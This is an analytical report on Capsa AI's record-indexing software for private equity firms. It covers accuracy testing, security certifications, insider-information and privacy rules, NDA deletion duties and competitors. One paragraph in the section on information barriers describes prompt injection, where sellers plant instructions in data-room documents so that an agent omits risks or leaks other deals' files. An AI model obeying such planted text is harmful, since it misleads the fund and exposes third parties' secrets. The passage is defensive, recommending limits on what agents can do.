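precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents found

recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents

A reviewer can estimate precision by reading what the software found. Recall also depends on what it didn't find, so measuring it requires a separate list of the relevant documents. The software is more likely to miss something when a question needs several documents. If it finds each of three necessary documents 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

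Software can make such gaps easier to see by reporting which documents it has read. For Northgate, it could list all 40 contracts and mark each one as read, unreadable or inaccessible to the user. This works well for a data room, which has a known list of files, but less well for 20 years of email, where nobody knows how many messages about a subject exist.

### A test on the firm's own closed deals

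A fund can measure both kinds of error on deals it has already finished, because its staff know or can establish the answers. Capsa sells trials on a customer's own records, and a trial would be a good time to run this test. One workable design uses 20 deals and ten questions about each. The sample should include deals the firm turned down, old deals with scanned documents and, if possible, deals whose teams still work at the firm.

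People who worked on the deals should write the questions and answers before they see any output from the software. Some questions should ask for a single figure, some should depend on a scanned table and some should require several documents. A few should have no answer in the records, to test whether the software says so or returns a made-up answer. The same people should also mark the facts that would have changed the price or the decision, so that errors in those facts count for more than a wrong date.

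To measure recall, two people can search separately for all the documents relevant to a question. Suppose one finds 40, the other finds 36 and 30 are on both lists. Together they have found 46. A method that biologists use to count wild animals gives an estimate of the true total:

40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48

The two people found 46 documents between them, and the estimated total is 48, so about two more probably exist that neither person found. If the software finds 36 of the 46 known documents, its recall on those is 78%. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, so if both people miss the same badly named folder, the true total is higher.

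To test memo writing, the firm should remove the final memo and everything dated after the partners' decision, or the agent may copy the answer. The model's training data may also include what later happened to a well-known company, so obscure or recent deals are better. For questions about why the firm turned a company down, the minutes and later emails should stay in, because the agent needs them to answer.

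The firm should then compare the software with realistic alternatives. It could give the same questions to employees who didn't work on the deals, using the existing search tools, and to a general AI assistant with access to the same files. Everyone should log their time, including time spent checking and correcting AI answers. Asking each question several times, in slightly different words, would reveal the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found.

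The number of questions determines how much the firm can learn. For an accuracy of p measured on n questions, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the software answers 90% of test questions correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points with 200 questions and 11 with 30. The real margin is wider, because answers about the same deal tend to be right or wrong together. Measuring the rate of rare but serious mistakes takes even more data. If the software misses no crucial document in 60 attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

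## What must a fund settle before an outside company indexes its deal records?

Many of a private equity firm's records contain other companies' secrets. Before a seller opens its data room, it normally has each possible buyer sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). *AI and M&A NDAs* (2026), a guide by the US law firm KJK, lists trade secrets and financial forecasts among the information sellers typically share under NDAs. The agreements also protect the many companies the private equity firm turned down.

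The records also contain personal data, such as the salaries of a target's staff or the bank details of the fund's individual investors. Some contain material non-public information (MNPI), meaning confidential facts that could move a security's price. For example, a fund that lends to a company with listed bonds might learn that the company is about to miss a payment. The law restricts trading on such facts.

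Before a fund connects Capsa AI's index to Outlook and SharePoint, it has to find out whether it may share its deal records, as well as whether Capsa would keep them safe. *Confidential information, NDAs and AI*, a guide from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, warns that an NDA may not allow the use of an AI platform even if the platform is secure.

### Capsa's four protections

Capsa says it is SOC 2 Type II certified, offers single-tenant deployment and regional hosting, and doesn't train AI models on clients' data, according to FinTech Global. Press reports give no contract terms for any of these.

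A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls, such as how it grants access to customer data and responds to security incidents. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to 12 months. For example, the accountant might check that the company promptly closed the accounts of a sample of employees who left during that time. Such testing gives a fund some assurance that its supplier isn't careless.

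Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Blueflame AI, a Capsa competitor, says its report covers security, availability and confidentiality. Press reports don't mention which optional categories Capsa chose. None of the five categories measures how often an AI model answers correctly, so a supplier with a clean report could still sell software that misreads a target's EBITDA. Processing integrity comes closest, but it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, as its operator intended.

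A fund should ask for Capsa's full SOC 2 report and check its dates and scope. *Security and Compliance in Private Markets*, by the software vendor InvestorFlow, warns that a certification may cover a different product from the one the customer installed. A profile of Capsa on the jobs site Simplify lists SOC 2 as still in progress, though parts of the profile seem to predate the Series A. Capsa's first Type II report may therefore be recent and cover only a few months.

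Single-tenant deployment means the supplier runs a separate copy of its software and database for one customer. In the more common multi-tenant design, customers share a system and the code keeps their data apart. The difference matters because two of Capsa's customers could be bidding for the same company. A faulty filter in a shared database could show one bidder the other's maximum price, but the same fault would not expose a rival's data if each bidder had its own database. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways From the Contracting Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit* (2026), lawyers at the event said their IT departments were sceptical that AI companies could keep data separate.

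Capsa says single tenancy, where a customer gets its own copy of the system, is optional. A fund therefore has to ask for it and find out which parts would be separate, such as the search index, logs and encryption keys. Capsa's support staff may still have access to every copy, and all the copies may send text to the same AI model provider. A separate copy also doesn't stop one team at the fund from seeing another team's records.

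Regional hosting keeps stored data in a chosen part of the world, which helps a fund comply with laws and contracts that restrict sending data abroad. Simplify lists the United States, the EU, Australia and the Asia-Pacific region as Capsa's options. A passage stored in Frankfurt still leaves the EU if the software sends it to a model in Virginia or an engineer in New York opens it to investigate a fault. US authorities can also order American cloud companies to hand over data they store in other countries.

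Capsa's promise not to train on client data addresses the risk that a model trained on a fund's records will reveal its secrets to someone else. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) warns that training data can reappear in a model's output, sometimes word for word. But Pulse 2.0 described the promise as covering "its models", and Capsa now relies on models from other companies. A fund needs the promise to cover those companies too.

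A supplier that never trains AI on a fund's documents can still store them. Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester of the law firm Venable argue in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) that asking only about training misses the more immediate source of leaks, which is the data AI agents retain. Agents often keep logs, embeddings and summaries after a task ends, and can reuse them in later work.

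Unless Capsa runs an open-source model itself, the outside model provider receives each question and the passages retrieved for it, and may keep copies. Some providers keep inputs and outputs to look for abuse, according to Dasseti's *AI Without Compromise*. Dasseti, which sells software to investors, says it negotiated an exemption from Microsoft. Capsa has not announced a similar arrangement. Capsa can also switch models, which can change the companies that handle a fund's text, so the fund should ask for a current list of them, notice of any addition and the right to refuse one.

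### Which duties fall on the fund, and which on its supplier

Most of the relevant US and EU rules apply to the firm that manages the fund, and that firm remains responsible even if a supplier makes a mistake.

| Rule | What it protects | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 204A, US Investment Advisers Act | Markets, from misuse of MNPI | The manager |
| Regulation S-P (US) | Personal information about financial customers | The manager, which must also oversee suppliers |
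| General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR (EU) | Personal data about anyone | Both, with different duties |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, DORA (EU) | Financial firms' technology | The manager, and any supplier the EU designates as critical |

Section 204A, codified in the U.S. Code's *§ 80b–4a*, requires investment advisers, including private equity managers, to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies against the misuse of material nonpublic information (MNPI). The policies must be reasonably designed for the adviser's business. This duty doesn't apply to Capsa because it is a software supplier, but its employees would break insider trading law if they traded on what they read in a client's files.

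A manager can violate Section 204A even if nobody trades illegally. In August 2024 the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, announced a $1.8 million penalty against Sound Point Capital Management. Sound Point made loans and also traded collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are securities backed by pools of company loans. As a lender, it sometimes received material nonpublic information about companies whose loans were in those pools. In 2019 it began checking for such information before trades, but only for CLOs it managed, and it did not put the checks into a written policy until 2022. It had no written policy for other managers' CLOs until June 2024.

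WilmerHale's *SEC Enforcement Actions Reflect Expanding Focus on Advisers' Policies and Procedures* (2024) adds that Sound Point's portfolio manager had obtained the compliance department's permission before selling. The SEC still found a wilful violation because the firm had no written policy for that situation. A month later the SEC charged Marathon Asset Management, whose policies did not adequately address MNPI it might receive on informal committees of creditors. Both cases suggest that a general policy is not enough when a firm has a specific way of receiving inside information. An index creates one, because its answer to a colleague's question can include a fact that was previously only in a lender's mailbox. The firm's written policy should therefore cover the index by name.

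Regulation S-P covers a smaller set of records, those with non-public personal information about customers of financial institutions. The SEC amended it in 2024, and the changes now apply to all SEC-registered advisers. *Regulation S-P Amendments* (Russ and Connors, 2026) gives the compliance deadlines as 3 December 2025 for advisers with more than $1.5 billion under management and 3 June 2026 for the rest. The amendments also brought in advisers that manage only private funds. The old rule left them out because it covered only an adviser's own customers, and an individual who invests in a fund is the fund's customer. The rule doesn't protect a pension plan's information or a target's supply contracts.

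*Procedures to safeguard customer information*, in the eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, requires the adviser to notify affected people within 30 days of learning that someone has probably accessed their sensitive information. The adviser can skip the notice if it investigates and finds that substantial harm is unlikely. Its policies must also be designed to ensure that suppliers report any breach to the adviser within 72 hours of learning about it.

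The rule defines a service provider as one that serves the adviser directly. Capsa would qualify if it indexed investors' personal details, but the company behind the AI model serves Capsa and probably would not. If that company took ten days after discovering a breach to tell Capsa, Capsa took three days to tell the fund, and the fund used its full 30 days, investors would hear about the breach 43 days after its discovery. Capsa can shorten this delay only if its own suppliers agree to a deadline, and Russ and Connors report that large suppliers have little incentive to accept even the 72-hour deadline.

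An index that covers everything could also make a breach more expensive. If the adviser can't tell whose information an intruder saw, it must notify everyone whose sensitive information was in the affected system, except people it can reasonably rule out. Leaving investors' tax forms and bank details out of the index would avoid much of the problem, and deal teams rarely need them.

The GDPR covers far more of a fund's records, because it protects information about any identifiable person, including a target's employees and the banker who sent an email. The UK has a very similar law. The fund is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data and needs a legal basis for doing so. Capsa would be a "processor", acting on the fund's instructions. Its own legal duties would include keeping the data secure, telling the fund about a breach without undue delay and getting the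 fund's permission before passing data to another processor, such as a model provider. Once the fund learns of a breach, it has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data (Morgan Lewis, 2025). The narrower definition would probably still cover most of a fund's emails, since they name their senders.

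DORA has applied since January 2025 and covers fund managers authorised in the EU, except the smallest. It generally doesn't apply to a US manager without an authorised EU business. Managers it covers must keep a register of their technology suppliers, and their contracts must specify where each supplier stores and processes data and how the manager would recover its data if the supplier became insolvent. Any fund would want the data-recovery clause in a contract with a 14-person startup. EU authorities directly supervise only the suppliers they designate as critical, and Capsa is unlikely to be designated because it is so small.

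### When a seller wants its documents back

Suppose the imaginary firm from earlier decides not to buy Northgate Dental. The seller asks it to return or destroy all confidential documents and certify in writing that it has done so, a common duty when a deal doesn't go ahead (The National Law Review, 2025). The firm had downloaded 1,200 files from the data room, and Capsa's software had cut them into 12,000 passages, each with its own embedding. An agent had also written summaries and a draft memo.

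A fund that has let an outside company index files it received under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) may already have broken that agreement. NDAs usually allow disclosure only to "Representatives", such as employees, lenders and professional advisers, and KJK warns that an AI provider may not qualify. Most NDAs in use were written before generative AI and with human recipients in mind, according to a June 2026 article in The National Law Review. Stephenson Harwood advises buyers not to treat an NDA that doesn't mention AI as permission to use it, because uploading a document may count as disclosing it even if no one at the AI company reads it.

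US courts have not settled whether an AI tool counts as a third party. Mayer Brown's *M&A Discovery in the AI Era* (2026) compares two cases about what parties must hand over in litigation. Heppner treated AI tools as third parties, so sharing information with them undermines its confidentiality, while Warner treated them as tools, so sharing may not undermine it. Neither case was about a buyer's NDA, so they offer only limited guidance on such agreements.

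Some newer agreements do mention AI. Baker (2026), in *AI clauses in NDAs*, published by Carta, quotes a clause that bans putting confidential information into any AI model, public or private, for training, "inference, or any other purpose". Inference means running a trained model to get an output, which includes computing an embedding. The firm would breach that clause as soon as Capsa's software embedded the first confidential passage, even if nobody asked the software a question. This could easily happen by accident if a connector automatically indexes every new file in SharePoint.

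Buyers usually negotiate such clauses down, according to Baker. The typical compromise bans public AI tools but allows controlled business systems, as long as nobody trains a model on the information. Carta's law firm works for private funds, which benefit from permissive terms, but KJK advises both buyers and sellers and describes a similar compromise. A fund should agree on the terms before it opens the data room and keep the files out of the index until it has.

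If Northgate's seller allowed indexing, the firm still has to delete what the software produced. According to Terms.Law's *AI In NDAs* (2025), older agreements don't treat AI logs or vector indexes as copies. The firm should delete them anyway, because someone can often reconstruct much of a short passage from the embedding stored in a vector index.

| What remains | What the firm can do |
|---|---|
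| 1,200 downloaded files | Delete them from SharePoint, email and laptops |
| Passages, keyword entries and embeddings | Have Capsa delete everything with the deal's label, then search for strays |
| Summaries, memo drafts and saved answers | Have a lawyer decide what the agreement covers |
| Capsa's backups | Wait until Capsa overwrites them |
| The model provider's logs | Rely on the provider's deletion period |

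If Capsa deletes the passages while the files are still in SharePoint, the connector may index the files again the next night. The deal labels also have to be accurate, because if 2% of the passages have the wrong label or none, deleting by label leaves 240 behind. Staff can find many of these by searching for the company's names and its project code name.

Pierce and Phemester argue that most AI systems offer no reliable way to withdraw information. This is a strong argument against training a model on a seller's documents, because the model mixes what it learns from many sources and nobody can easily isolate one company's contribution. It is less convincing against indexing them, because an index is a database from which the operator can delete individual entries. Backups and the model provider's logs are harder to clear, since the firm can't inspect or erase them itself.

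The firm should therefore be careful about what it certifies. Eric Ostroff, a lawyer writing in Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreement Drafting Must Account for AI’s Risks* (2026), recommends that NDAs require reasonable efforts to delete data held by the AI provider, and that certificates acknowledge any data the firm can't reach. He thinks this limitation may be manageable if the firm used a business platform that promises not to retain inputs or train on them, and can document which platform it used and on what terms. Ostroff also wants buyers to disclose on request which AI tools they used, but Baker objects to clauses that require a list of every internal system. A list of only the tools that handled the seller's documents should satisfy both.

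The memo is the hardest case because NDAs often define confidential information to include notes and analyses based on it, so the duty to destroy may extend to the firm's own work. Many agreements let the buyer keep a copy for legal or compliance reasons, and US advisers must keep some business records for five years. But a compliance exception is a poor reason to leave the memo where every deal team can search it. The firm should move it to an archive that only its legal and compliance staff can open.

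Even if the firm is allowed to keep the memo, it may not be free to reuse it. KJK notes that NDAs typically allow a buyer to use the information only to evaluate the transaction they cover. If the firm uses Northgate's profit margins two years later to value a rival, it could breach the agreement. This limits Capsa's central promise of making a fund's past deals useful in new ones. The firm can more safely reuse its own general conclusions, such as a rule against buying clinic chains that lose more than a fifth of their dentists each year, as long as they don't reveal the seller's figures. Confidentiality duties often expire after a few years. A firm that records each agreement's expiry date and permitted uses alongside the deal label could add old memos to the index as their restrictions end.

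### Barriers between teams, and documents that mislead an agent

Some investment firms have both a credit team and an equity team. Suppose the credit team has lent to a listed maker of dental equipment and learns that the company's profits have collapsed. If the equity team is thinking of selling shares in the company, an information barrier must keep the news from that team. The barrier consists of separate files and access rights, rules about who may talk to whom, and a compliance department that monitors both teams.

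Filtering search results by each user's access rights enforces only part of the barrier, because an agent can still reveal restricted information in what it writes. A senior partner with access to both teams' files could ask for a summary of the dental industry and save it in a shared folder. If the summary mentions that one equipment maker is in trouble, the equity team can learn this without access to the loan file. Software can reduce this risk by giving each summary the strictest access limits of any document used to write it.

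Separate indexes make a stronger barrier. OpenAI tells financial firms that they can create several ChatGPT workspaces for this purpose, and a fund could ask Capsa for the same arrangement. However, neither team could then search the other's history, even for harmless material such as a ten-year-old market study. Compliance staff also need a way to restrict access to a company's records quickly, because a deal team may receive material nonpublic information (MNPI) in an ordinary email exchange.

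An agent may also follow commands planted in the documents it reads, because a language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text and can fail to distinguish them. Someone who wants to influence a fund could therefore add instructions for its AI system to leave out a risk, for example, or pass on information about another deal. Norris and colleagues list tampering with the data a system retrieves among the risks companies should guard against. Private equity firms are unusually exposed because much of what they index comes from sellers and their bankers, who want a high price.

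Newer models resist such instructions better, but a fund shouldn't rely on the model alone. The most useful precaution is to limit what an agent can do after it has read an outsider's documents. If the agent can't send messages or change records, a planted instruction can still distort a memo but can't make the agent send another deal's files to a stranger. This has mattered more for Capsa since March 2026, when it added two-way synchronisation with Outlook, according to Simplify. An agent that drafts a memo from a seller's data room and the fund's own archive has access to both hostile text and secrets, so the fund has a strong reason to require approval for the agent's outgoing emails.

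## Can Capsa AI compete with model makers, rival startups and in-house tools?

Capsa AI uses other companies' language models and its clients' records, which is why The Next Web called defensibility the open question about the June 2026 funding round. The companies that supply Capsa's models are adding their own products, and a searchable index of a fund's records could become a standard feature of other companies' software. Since then, OpenAI has launched a product for financial firms, and Operand, another startup selling to private equity, has raised $31 million. Capsa appears to have announced nothing since mid-June, so there is no public evidence of how it has done against these competitors.

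### Why the investors expect Capsa to hold its ground

Capsa's lead investors think that software built for finance will beat general tools there and that the product improves with use. Krzysztof Bialkowski of TX Ventures said in FinTech Global that it "compounds with every workflow and every piece of institutional knowledge captured". Dinkar Jetley of Pivot Investment Partners said in a statement printed by Pulse 2.0 that he expected a "compounding knowledge layer" to define competitive advantage in the industry.

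Harvey and Legora, which both sell AI made for law firms, give the first argument some support. But model makers can acquire specialised knowledge too. OpenAI designed its finance product with the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore. According to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude on finance tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results. Nicholas Lin, who leads Anthropic's financial products, said the training uses no client data.

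Knowledge that fits into written instructions, such as the usual order of an investment memo, is easier to copy than the careful parsing and matching of old records.

The second argument combines benefits to a single client with benefits shared across clients. If an employee at one of Capsa's clients corrects the index to treat Project Enamel and HDC Holdings as the same company, every later search at that firm improves, but Capsa's other clients gain nothing, and Capsa can't share the correction without revealing a confidential deal.

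| What builds up with use | Who benefits | How a rival could match it |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed memos, emails and scans | The fund that supplied them | By indexing the same files |
| Corrected names, drafts and access rights | The fund whose staff corrected them | By repeating the work or importing the results |
| Workflows that a fund has adapted | That fund | By copying the written instructions |
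| Better parsers, connectors and tests | All of Capsa's clients | By hiring enough engineers |
| Experience of installing the software | New clients | By doing more installations |

The value that builds up therefore helps Capsa keep clients more than it helps win new ones. A fund choosing its first index compares products that all start empty. Better parsers and connectors carry over from one client to the next, but a rival with more engineers may improve its own faster.

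Even the cost of leaving may be modest. If a fund has two million documents, split into 20 million passages of about 500 tokens each, a new supplier could compute all the embeddings for about $1,000, assuming a price of ten cents per million tokens. Reading a million scanned pages at a cent each would add $10,000.

Human work costs more. If staff spent 15 minutes confirming names, final drafts and access rights for each of 5,000 old deals, the work would take 1,250 hours. At about $134 an hour, the rate implied by estimates from Capsa's early investors, that would cost roughly $168,000. A fund that can export those corrections in a usable format avoids most of this cost when it switches. Capsa has not published its export terms, and a fund should settle them before its staff start making corrections.

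Leigh Coney, a consultant to private equity firms, told ION Analytics that any firm can now prepare its data quickly, which used to take a long time. If so, Capsa could install its software sooner, but a replacement would benefit just as much.

### What Anthropic sells to the same firms

Anthropic launched a set of plugins for Claude Cowork, its AI product for office work, on 24 February 2026, according to Business Today (2026). A plugin is a package of instructions and connections for a particular kind of job. The private equity plugin covers much of what Capsa's workflows do. Anthropic's *Install financial services plugins for Cowork* lists its tasks as finding and screening deals, running due diligence checklists, drafting investment memos and monitoring the companies a fund owns. A separate core plugin builds valuations and leveraged buyout models.

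The plugins are open source, and a firm can edit their text files to add, for example, its own terminology or memo format, then distribute its version to staff through a private marketplace. It still has to pay for Claude and may need subscriptions to the data services the plugins connect to. For a fund that mainly wants a first draft in its usual format, the plugins are a cheap alternative to Capsa.

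The plugin is weaker on the firm's history. Open Skill Index's *Financial-services-plugins deal-sourcing* reproduces the instructions Claude follows when it looks for companies to buy. To check whether the firm already knows a company, Claude searches the user's Gmail and the firm's Slack, then asks the user about any earlier contact. In the Harbour Dental example, the employee joined three years after the firm turned the company down, so she has no old emails about it and would say there had been no contact. A firm could rewrite this step to search its CRM, but someone would first have to enter the code name there.

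Claude can search more widely through other features. Anthropic's *Claude and your productivity platforms* describes enterprise search, which covers all the tools a company has connected and is available to every organisation on a Team or Enterprise plan. Claude's ability to search SharePoint, Outlook and Microsoft Teams is very close to Capsa's basic offer.

Claude and Capsa differ in how they search. According to Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector*, Claude can see only what the user could already open. The new employee couldn't find the partner's email explaining the Harbour Dental decision unless someone had sent it to her or saved it in a shared folder. An index that copied those permissions would hide the email too. Capsa would do better only if the firm gave people access by deal instead of by mailbox, which Capsa's access controls may allow.

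Anthropic advises users who get incomplete results to name the SharePoint site, give a date range, use exact phrases and split complicated questions into simpler ones. That is reasonable for someone looking for a document they remember, but much less useful to someone who doesn't know that the deal happened in 2021 or that colleagues called it Project Enamel. Claude can partly make up for this by searching repeatedly, though a product that had already matched the names would have a clear advantage.

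In May 2026 Anthropic added ten agents for financial work. Some would be useful to a private equity firm, including agents that build financial models, review valuations and prepare people for meetings. Others do work for banks or accounting departments, such as closing the books each month. Anthropic also connected Claude to data rooms run by SS&C Intralinks, so it can search a seller's documents and answer due diligence questions. Together with tools for Excel, Word and PowerPoint, this covers most of a deal team's daily work. A fund would still have to assemble these parts and maintain its own instructions, while Capsa can sell similar tools as one product and help install it.

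### What OpenAI offers

ChatGPT can also search a company's records. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a feature that answers questions using information from connected programs such as SharePoint, Slack and Google Drive. Like Claude, it follows each user's existing permissions, and OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. Capsa's promise not to train on customers' data therefore does little to distinguish it from the model makers' business products.

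ChatGPT for Financial Services, launched on 10 September 2026, adds financial data and closer control over documents. OpenAI started with investment banking and equity research (the study of listed companies) and plans to move into other kinds of finance. The product includes PitchBook and Crunchbase data on private companies and more than 50 connectors, including ones for the data room company Datasite and the software company Intapp. Administrators can load their firm's own Word, Excel and PowerPoint templates.

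OpenAI stores and indexes the built-in financial data itself because, it says, this improves search and makes precise citations possible. On 16 October, however, OpenAI (2026) retired the connectors that administrators used to synchronise some customer files in advance, and directed customers to apps that search Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams in real time. OpenAI's indexing of financial data supports Capsa's argument that preparing records in advance leads to better answers. Retiring the connectors leaves much of that preparation for customers' files to companies like Capsa, though OpenAI could change course again.

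Most private equity firms are also much smaller than the customers OpenAI is targeting. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI hopes to supply "the one product" that banks with tens of thousands of employees will need. Only institutions that OpenAI considers eligible can buy it. That gives Capsa some time with smaller firms, but less protection at the large ones it is also pursuing. Capsa said in June that it had never lost a paid trial to a competing platform, but that was three months before OpenAI's launch.

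### Joint ventures with private equity firms

Anthropic also has a joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. InvestmentNews put the total commitment at about $1.5 billion. Other investors include Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, the Singaporean fund GIC and Sequoia. The new company is a consultancy that will help businesses, including those the private equity firms own, install AI. OpenAI was finalising a similar venture in May 2026.

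These ventures mostly don't compete with Capsa directly. ION Analytics found that private equity's partnerships with model makers largely concern the companies the funds own, and Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* describes Anthropic's venture as separate from its finance products.

They could still affect which supplier a fund chooses. A firm that part-owns a business installing Claude has some reason to use Claude too, and its technology staff will get to know Anthropic's people. But such a stake doesn't rule out other products. Sequoia invested in Anthropic's venture and also co-led a funding round for Rowspace, probably Capsa's closest rival.

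### Startups with similar products

Rowspace sells software that combines a fund's documents, accounts and presentations so that staff can use them in decisions. It launched publicly in February 2026 with $50 million from two funding rounds (Schwartz, 2026, *AI financial platform Rowspace raises $50 million led by Sequoia*). Its two founders are Michael Manapat, who previously held senior technical jobs at the payments company Stripe and the software company Notion, and Yibo Ling, who led finance teams at Uber and Binance.

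Manapat said about ten leading firms had contracts with Rowspace worth at least $1 million a year each. This implies annual revenue of around $10 million or more once all the contracts are running. To reach the same level after growing 14-fold, Capsa would have needed ARR of more than $700,000 before its Series A, when it was probably less than 18 months old. Rowspace hasn't named its customers either, but its figures give a much better idea of its size than Capsa's percentages.

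Rowspace processes data inside each customer's own cloud account and doesn't take possession of it. That arrangement is stronger than running a separate copy of the software on the supplier's servers, and some funds may insist on it.

Capsa could also use Manapat's argument against general AI models. He said that an agent searching in real time can't guarantee that it has looked at all the available information, so Rowspace does much of its analysis in advance. He also admitted that software and user interfaces alone will be hard to defend as models improve. If he is right, Capsa's workflows will lose value sooner than its index, where it competes with Rowspace, which has more than twice its funding.

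The table compares Capsa with Rowspace and four other startups.

| Company | Main product for investors | Funding or owner | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsa AI | Index of a fund's records, with workflows | $20 million in total | Unnamed, including some of the largest firms |
| Rowspace | Analysis of a fund's own data | $50 million in two rounds | About ten on seven-figure contracts, unnamed |
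| Operand | Due diligence using unusual data sources | $31 million in two rounds | Not given at its funding announcement |
| Hebbia | Search and analysis of large document sets | $130 million round in 2024 | Investment firms and banks |
| Rogo | AI analyst for bankers and investors | $50 million round in April 2025 | Mainly investment banks and funds |
| Blueflame AI | Assistant and workflows for private capital | Datasite bought it in 2025 | Include Charlesbank |

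Hebbia and Rogo each raised more in a single round than Capsa has raised in total, at least a year before Capsa's Series A. Both sell to banks as well, which gives them a larger market but may leave them less time for the details of a private equity firm's records. In Sacra's *Alex Johnson, co-founder & CEO of Velvet, on vertical AI*, Johnson, whose company sells AI to venture investors, named Hebbia and Rogo as the products private equity firms would consider buying.

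Datasite, which bought Blueflame, runs data rooms, so it is already involved in many deals and can offer AI to the firms that use them. Capsa has to win access to each fund separately. The sale also suggests that a data room or CRM company without a good index might buy Capsa to get one.

Operand competes less directly with Capsa. In *Private equity research startup raises $31M*, Shen (2026) reported that the startup looks for an advantage in non-traditional data sources and uses AI to process more of them. A fund could use Operand to find new information about a company and Capsa to retrieve what the fund's staff already knew, though the two products would still compete for the same technology budget.

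Other suppliers cover parts of what Capsa calls an operating system. In November 2026, 73 Strings launched an agent that extracts revenue, debt and other figures from the reports of companies a fund owns, and a person then approves the figures (Bacudo, 2026, *73 Strings launches AI tool for private markets reporting*). Four days before Capsa announced its round, *Deal Roundup* (Didymus, 2026) reported that the software company Palantir and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis have a platform for fundraising and fund operations. With 14 employees, Capsa will struggle to match specialists in all these areas.

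### Suppliers that already keep the records

Companies that hold a fund's official records are connecting them directly to Claude and ChatGPT. Carta, which keeps ownership records and fund accounts, has a plugin that lets deal teams query its CRM from inside Claude. Carta gives the example of asking how many meetings a firm has had with a counterparty this year. Capsa also aims to answer such questions, but a firm that already uses Carta's CRM can get the answers without installing another index.

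Carta's plugins leave arithmetic to fixed Python programs, according to Carta's *The future of private capital operations is here*. Tribe Capital, an investment firm and Carta customer, reported in Carta's *AI Resources* that the plugin cut a complicated reconciliation from one week to one day.

Chronograph, which helps investors monitor and value the companies they own, has made its clients' data available in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Juniper Square, which sells software for running funds, has opened its system to agents from any model maker. It has spent 12 years building rules into its software, compared with about three years at most for Capsa, and argues that general tools can't reproduce those rules.

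Each of these suppliers mainly covers its own records. Carta may have a record of a meeting with Harbour Dental, but not of what a partner later wrote about departing dentists. An agent with several connectors could search Carta, Chronograph and Outlook in turn, and this approach threatens Capsa most.

Cahill (2026), in *The Private Markets Tech Stack (Part 2)*, argues that this approach has a limit, because an assistant can't make data consistent when five systems update at different times and define the same terms differently. If a CRM lists a company's revenue for the calendar year and a monitoring system lists it for a financial year ending in June, an assistant could retrieve both figures correctly and still compare them wrongly. Cahill writes for Mantle, which sells a single data model as the solution. The objection also applies to Capsa, since putting both figures in one index doesn't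 reconcile them. Capsa would have to work out what each figure means, and press reports of its funding don't make clear whether it does.

### Building a system in-house

Some of the largest private equity firms have built systems that do much the same job as Capsa's. Warburg Pincus has an engine that analyses decades of investment memos, board papers and presentations, ION Analytics reported. EQT's Motherbrain began as a tool for finding deals and now also helps the firm's investment committee test ideas. Advent has a memo tool. These firms keep control of their records and can design the tools around how they invest.

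Building in-house tools is expensive, especially if they are meant to help with decisions. Daniel Angelucci of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told ION Analytics that firms will probably spend tens of millions of dollars on such tools without knowing quite what they will look like. A simple index costs far less, but someone has to maintain it. If that takes four engineers at $300,000 a year each, the annual cost is $1.2 million, or $1,000 per employee at a firm of 1,200 and $30,000 at a firm of 40.

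On those figures, Capsa should do best with firms that have plenty of old deals but too few people to justify an engineering team. In the Sacra interview, Johnson similarly estimated that 80% to 90% of venture capital firms would prefer to buy, and that mainly the biggest will build. But he has an obvious interest in that view, and private equity firms tend to have more money for technology than venture firms do. Shen reported that Operand is also betting that private equity firms will buy rather than build their tools.

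Several fairly small firms have built their own AI tools. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Turns to AI as a New Value Engine* describes Petra, an internal platform at Ethos Capital, which manages about $3.1 billion. Petra draws on email, Slack, public filings and the firm's own systems. Executives said it produces a company analysis in about 15 minutes, a task that used to take weeks. Brightstar, which manages about $5 billion, has created dozens of agents that map markets and write first drafts of memos.

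At Affirma Capital, an investment professional in India built a tool that tracks companies the firm might buy, along with their finances and past contact with the firm. ION Analytics reported that the firm was testing the tool and might develop it into a CRM. Coding agents let people who aren't software engineers build tools like this, but someone still has to fix connectors when another company changes its software, check access rights and keep the system running after its creator leaves.

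According to an EY survey cited by ION Analytics, four in five American private equity firms have appointed a chief AI officer. These officers could be good customers for Capsa because they have budgets and a mandate to get their firms using AI. They are also the most able to judge whether a tool is worth buying, and some will want to build their own.

### Combining several tools

Many firms both buy and build AI tools. Charlesbank, which manages more than $22 billion, uses ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot and Blueflame AI. The general assistants help with drafting and reasoning, while specialised tools update the CRM, fill in model templates and manage the list of possible deals. In a statement that Anthropic published, Carlyle described Claude as a core tool from investing to portfolio management. Carlyle also backs Chronograph.

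At firms like these, where employees already have Claude or ChatGPT, Capsa has to add enough to justify its price, but it doesn't have to be better at everything. Charlesbank's choices suggest that there is room for a specialist tool alongside a general one, although Charlesbank chose Blueflame for that role. By contrast, D Capital, a Japanese firm with about $700 million, considers commercially available systems good enough for most purposes.

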